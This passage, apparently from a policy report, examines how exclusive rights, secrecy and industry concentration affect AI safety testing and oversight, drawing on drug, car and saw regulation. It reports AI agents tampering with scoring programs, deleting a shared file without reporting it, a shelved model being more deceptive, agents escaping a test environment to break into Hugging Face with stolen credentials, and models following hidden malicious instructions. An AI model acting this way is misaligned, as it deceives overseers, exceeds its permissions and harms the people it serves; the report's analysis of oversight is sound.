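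Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as offensive language and bad advice, which more training steadily reduces. It leaves out catastrophes and assumes that regulators can enforce the rules perfectly. It is therefore better evidence about travel agency chatbots than about whether a leading developer would delay a dangerous model.

### Paying for tests with six months of exclusivity

American drug law ties extra profit to testing. Companies once had little reason to test medicines on children, because doctors could prescribe adult drugs to them anyway. Since 1997, a company that completes the children's trials the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requests has received six more months before generic versions can compete. The company gets the extension whether or not the drug works in children, so it doesn't need to hide a bad result to get it.

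The scheme has produced a lot of evidence. FDA's *Pediatric Exclusivity Granted* lists 327 approved drugs that have earned the extension. A study described in U.S. Pharmacist found that FDA requested studies 401 times from 1998 to 2012, and that companies completed them and earned exclusivity for 189 drugs. Of these drugs, 173 had new information about children added to their labels, and 108 gained approval for a new or wider use in children. For 78 drugs, the trials did not establish that the medicine worked in children, which is also useful for doctors to know.

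The public paid far more than the trials cost. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports on a study of 54 drugs that earned extensions between 2007 and 2012, after 141 trials with 20,240 children. The trials for a typical drug cost $36.4 million, and the median net return was $176 million. The median company earned a net return of 680 per cent on its investment.

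The reward depends on how well a drug sells to adults. Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs*, studied four cancer drugs whose trials cost $156 million and whose extensions earned $1,237 million. Ruxolitinib's extension earned $741 million, while eribulin's earned $42 million, barely more than the average trial cost of $39 million per drug. Only dasatinib, whose extension earned $389 million, was approved for children. The researchers in Brennan's article suggest replacing the extension with a fixed payment for each completed study, which would cost the public less for the best-selling drugs.

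Companies can also decline to do the studies. When they do, few drugs get studied through the scheme's fallback provisions, according to the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A separate law lets the FDA require children's studies for some new drugs, but companies have been slow to complete them. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 222 required studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies had finished 24 per cent by the original deadline and 55 per cent by the end of the period. The FDA has few ways to punish delay once a drug is on sale, whereas a company earns nothing from the exclusivity scheme until it finishes. The results of the two approaches are hard to compare directly, because companies accept the requests that pay best.

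Frontier AI has no patent term to extend, so a government would have to create a new right, such as a ban on rivals' selling an equally capable model for six months. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months, such a ban could double a leader's advantage and make being first much more valuable. The largest reward would also go to the most popular model, even if another model needed testing more. A fixed payment for completing the tests that a regulator chose, whatever the results, would keep the useful part of the drug scheme and avoid both problems.

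### Volvo's seat belt and SawStop's brake

A company can own a safety method. In 1959, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, which crosses both the lap and the chest and was designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it free of charge, so the patent was not an obstacle when governments began to require belts. Even with free access to the design, only about one in seven Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, before states started to fine those who refused.

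SawStop took the opposite course. Steve Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw that detects when its blade touches skin. The contact changes a weak electrical signal in the blade, and a brake then stops the blade within about five thousandths of a second. Gass offered to license the invention to the large tool makers, but they declined. He and his partners started their own company and began selling saws in 2004.

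In 2003 Gass had asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such protection on all table saws. The commission estimated that saw blades injure about 30,000 Americans a year, and in 2017 it proposed a rule that would limit how deeply a blade could cut a finger. Tool makers objected that the rule would make them dependent on a competitor's patents and would end the sale of cheap saws. Bosch, for example, had introduced a saw that protected fingers in a different way, but SawStop sued, and in 2017 a US trade agency barred imports of Bosch's product.

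In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one important patent if the rule took effect. Its rivals answered that other patents would still block them. More than twenty years after Gass's request, the commission had not adopted the rule. Patents gave the industry a strong argument against the rule, but price was also an obstacle, since the cheapest protected saws cost several times as much as basic models.

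The patents also helped the invention reach the market. Established companies had turned it down, and a start-up with nothing else to sell could hardly have raised money for a device that anyone might copy. Volvo could be generous because it earned its money from cars. The profit from an exclusive right can therefore pay for a safety invention, but the same right can later slow the invention's spread.

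### How far AI developers share their safety methods

Leading AI developers are closer to Volvo's position, because they earn money from their models and seldom from safety techniques. They have published many of their main safety methods. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, which became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Meta has released the weights of Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers for harmful content.

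Developers have reasons to share their safety work. An accident at one company can bring stricter rules or a loss of public trust for all of them, so each gains when its rivals are safer. Publication also attracts researchers who want credit for their findings. But some safety methods make a model more useful too, so a company that publishes them helps its competitors sell their products. Training on human judgements, for example, helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

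Twelve companies also published or updated general plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such risk management is still voluntary.

The working details are more often secret. Developers seldom release the exact rules their filters apply, the examples used to train the filters, or a full record of what failed. Some of this secrecy protects the public, because an attacker who knew a filter's rules could write prompts that evade them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, likewise keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. But secrecy also means that each developer has to rediscover what others already know, which is hardest for the smallest developers.

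Patents have played little visible part so far, and no leading developer has publicly sued a rival over a safety method, but that could change. Under *Desjardins*, a training method that makes a model itself harder to misuse would have a fair chance of qualifying for a patent, while a filter that applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of text might fail as Recentive's patents did. If a regulator then required the patented method, its owner would be in SawStop's position. OpenAI's pledge to use its patents only defensively is too vague to rule this out.

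### Cheating rates and a shelved model

Gray Swan's tracker, launched at the start of December 2026, can be used to compare how developers' models behave. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) writes that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

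Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results, including those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
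| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Their strong market position and the competition between them could explain this result equally well. Both are among the market leaders, which may help them pay for careful training, but they also compete closely for the same business customers, who do not want an agent that deletes their files.

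The two Google models are harder to explain with either account. The same company made both, with the same patents, profits and rivals, yet one cheated about eight times as often as the other. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, and differences in size, age or training could matter more than anything about the company. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, which fits the idea that smaller companies can afford less safety work, but so was one from Nvidia, which is among the most profitable companies in the world.

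OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is equally ambiguous. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in the table.

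A company with secure profits could easily afford to miss one release, but a company worried about losing customers to Anthropic would have reason not to sell them a deceptive model either. The delay was also short. In Gan's three-developer scenario, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning the race by less than 2 percentage points, so the episode is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay.

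To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a change in a developer's market power that was unrelated to the safety of its models. Galasso and Schankerman had something like this for patents, because judges were assigned to cases at random. Frontier AI has had no comparable change so far, and one would be hard to find with so few developers.

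## What secrecy and concentration do to outside oversight

Gray Swan could compare 20 models because anyone can buy access to them or download them. Outsiders need a developer's permission to learn how it trained a model, or what the model did inside the company before release. Oversight is the ability of regulators, auditors and outside researchers to learn such things and make developers change course. If exclusive rights reduce the number of developers, officials have fewer companies to watch, but each company is harder to examine if it relies on trade secrecy.

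Inside access matters because tests of a finished model can miss the worst problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm while the developer is still using it privately, the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo's main example is an incident OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo is paid to test models, so it gains from wider access, but the example supports its argument.

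### Few companies to watch, with more influence each

A regulator with $20 million a year for inspections can spend $5 million on each of four developers, but only $500,000 on each of forty. With four, it can also hire specialists who know each company's systems.

A few large companies are also better placed to influence the regulator than many small ones. Suppose weaker rules would save an industry $1 billion, and lobbying for them would cost $100 million. A company with a quarter of the market would save $250 million, so it would pay for the lobbying by itself. If there were 20 equal companies, each would save $50 million, and none would pay unless they could agree to share the cost.

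Aviation shows how concentration can work against a regulator. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the Federal Aviation Administration knew which company to inspect, but it let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

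Frontier developers lobby for different AI policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports stricter rules. Their disagreement makes it harder for any one company to control the debate, but it would probably weaken if only one or two developers remained.

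### What disclosure laws let companies withhold

Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are starting to make parts of AI risk management compulsory. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report when it releases a new model. Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public does not see these summaries.

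Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but would first need a reason to suspect that one had occurred.

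SB 53 remains in force, but the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. The framework has not been enacted, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

AB 2013, another California law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the rough number of items, and whether the data is copyrighted or licensed. It has no exemption for trade secrets and, unlike SB 53, it applies to small developers too.

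xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids, and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose any.

Both sides can cite earlier rulings. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, but that a company that knowingly submits data in return for permission to sell a pesticide cannot object when the government uses the data as the law provides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists public. California is in a stronger position than Massachusetts because it asks developers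 for a summary, whereas Massachusetts required ingredient lists. But California offers developers less in return than the pesticide law gave Monsanto, whose rivals could not rely on its data for a period.

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials get much more information than the public, which gets a summary of each model's training data. Developers write this summary using a template from the European Commission. They must name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most text, but for material licensed from publishers they need only confirm that they have licences. The public therefore learns least about exclusive deals, the ones that could shut rivals out.

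Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand internal documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its staff must keep trade secrets confidential. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

Copyright can also help outsiders learn about developers, because a court can order a developer to hand over internal records when authors sue it. The public learned about Anthropic's and Meta's use of pirate libraries largely through *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, before any law required a summary of training data. Licensing deals and settlements end this source of information, because the parties usually keep the details private.

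### The legal risk of testing a model without permission

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon has to try to make it do so. Most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a developer can close her account and perhaps sue her for breach of contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this threat discourages independent research, and that companies' own researcher access programmes are no substitute because the companies choose who takes part.

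Copyright law may add to the risk. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, which could include the software around a model. The Library of Congress considers exemptions every three years. In 2024 it rejected one for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office found that researchers' main obstacles were account closures and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove.

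Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits if they reported flaws responsibly, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Many software companies already promise the legal protection to people who look for security holes. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have made a similar promise to the independent evaluators they approve, but it does not cover researchers whom no company has approved.

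Developers can reasonably object that a company wanting to distil a model could claim to be doing research. Some of the questions from the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported might have looked like safety tests. Universities or another independent body could register researchers under their real names, which would separate most of them from fraudsters without letting the developer decide who qualifies.

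### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees know more than any outside tester, but their contracts require them to keep the company's secrets. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

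OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not give details or connect the dismissals to METR. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests.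 In a joint letter, they denied leaking to the press and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the evidence is confidential. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it also decides what counts as mishandling. The law gives an employee in Korbak's position little protection. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, and federal trade secret law protects confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or a lawyer. Neither law protects conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

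The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or narrow its access. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would work with access to some of the company's internal resources.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice |
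| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Two pilot assessments at OpenAI show what an outside inspection looks like when the inspected company sets the limits. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.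 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

That last right is valuable because readers will at least know where the gaps are. It goes further than SB 53, under which the company describes its own redactions. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers in September. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI.

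### How drug regulators handle secrets

Drug regulators have dealt with confidential research for decades. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the FDA its full trial results and let inspectors into its factories. FDA staff who reveal trade secrets can go to prison. Because the company needs approval to sell the drug, the agency rarely has to argue about access.

How well confidential inspection protects patients depends on how well the inspector does its job, and such inspection can leave doctors misinformed. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published about them. The FDA had judged 51 per cent of the trials positive, but 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive because companies and researchers had left many failures unpublished or described them as successes.

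Europe has gone further, and in 2016 the European Medicines Agency began publishing companies' clinical reports on each drug after deciding whether to approve it. The company can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. In the first year, it allowed commercial redactions on only about 0.01 per cent of 1.3 million pages. It later paused the programme for several years while it moved from London to Amsterdam. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld the release of trial documents under a separate policy. It ruled that a company must show concretely how publication would harm it, which is much the same as what the judge in xAI's case asked for.

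European drug companies kept investing in trials partly because publication did not let rivals use the results. Data protection rules stop a generic manufacturer from relying on the original trials for eight years, even if it can read them. Regulators can enforce this easily because generic manufacturers need approval too.

AI regulators could copy the first two parts of this system, which are full access for officials and an independent decision on what to redact. They could not easily copy the third, because if a developer published a training method that made its models more honest, rivals could use it without permission, possibly without anyone noticing. Regulators could therefore publish what a developer tested, how often the model failed and what the company did about it, while keeping the training method confidential. Failure rates would help a competitor much less than the method,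 and Gray Swan already publishes such rates for released models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The accord sets out four layers of control, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as internal controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

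The accord includes no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. Gan calculates that the accord would not slow the race, since each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up.

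Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in early December to each form a monitoring team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies choose and pay them.

The accord shows both effects of concentration. Trump could bring most of the leading American developers together, and two months later they had a timetable. That would have been much harder with sixty companies. But the same few companies accepted only terms they can abandon without a fine.

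Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. It would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

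David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. His concern has some basis, because the fixed cost of testing is hardest on small developers. Lawmakers could reduce this problem with a revenue threshold like the $500 million in SB 53. Companies that can afford testing, including well-funded followers such as Amazon, would then pay for it, while start-ups that adapt existing models would be exempt.

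### When cooperation on safety breaks antitrust law

The wait Amodei describes would be legally risky as a private agreement between competitors. American courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they condemn outright agreements to fix prices or restrict output. They could see a joint promise to delay new models as an agreement to restrict output.

A good motive is a weak defence for restricting competition. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

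Cooperation can also make products less safe. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American car makers, alleging that they had agreed to share patents on pollution controls free of charge and to delay fitting them. Under such an agreement, no company could gain an advantage by developing a better device. The companies settled without admitting the allegations. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers now share safety methods voluntarily and free of charge. This would raise similar doubts if they also agreed not to compete on safety.

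Most of the accord carries little antitrust risk, because hiring auditors does not restrict what anyone sells. But the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and standards can exclude rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members who voted against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. If six leading developers wrote a standard only they could meet, they would face the same objection.

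White House approval would not necessarily protect the companies in the accord. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices, although they said government officials knew and approved. Customers, excluded rivals and state governments can also sue, and a later administration may see the accord differently.

Congress can remove the risk by passing a law that requires the delay, and companies may lobby together for such a law. The government has also granted limited protection in emergencies. In 2020 it used a Cold War defence law to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic.

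Outside evaluators could help with another antitrust problem. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress, but competitors that exchange development plans risk an investigation. An evaluator could see every company's plans and tell the companies only whether each one was keeping to the agreed limit.

### Models outside any agreement

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not sign the accord, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft. If the signatories restrict a dangerous capability, the restriction works only until someone else releases a model with it. Open-weight models lag by a few months, which gives software companies time to fix security holes but no lasting protection.

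Amodei's proposed wait could use up almost all of the leaders' advantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind, so a single 90-day wait would let Moonshot nearly catch up if it kept its pace. The leaders' advantage is probably larger than this, because they also have unreleased models. If Anthropic is right that Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, Moonshot might also slow down, because it would have to wait for new ones to copy.

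Regulators have some power over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, and it requires a training-data summary even for open-weight models. China requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator, though these checks focus heavily on political content. But regulators cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a fine has little effect on a company with no European assets.

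Stricter intellectual property law can also do little about training in China. The International Trade Commission, which kept Bosch's saw out of the United States, can block physical goods, but a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that it has no power over digital files sent from abroad. Sanctions could slow a foreign developer, but they would not affect models it has already released.

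Open-weight models are easier to inspect than closed ones. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own computers. It found that agents built on one of them were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data. The centre needed no permission, and DeepSeek could not redact the report. But the test did not show how DeepSeek had trained the models, and the centre could not make DeepSeek fix them.

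Sanctions could also lead Moonshot to stop publishing weights and sell access only through its own servers. That would stop people from removing the model's safeguards on their own computers, but Moonshot would decide which American researchers could test the model and on what terms.
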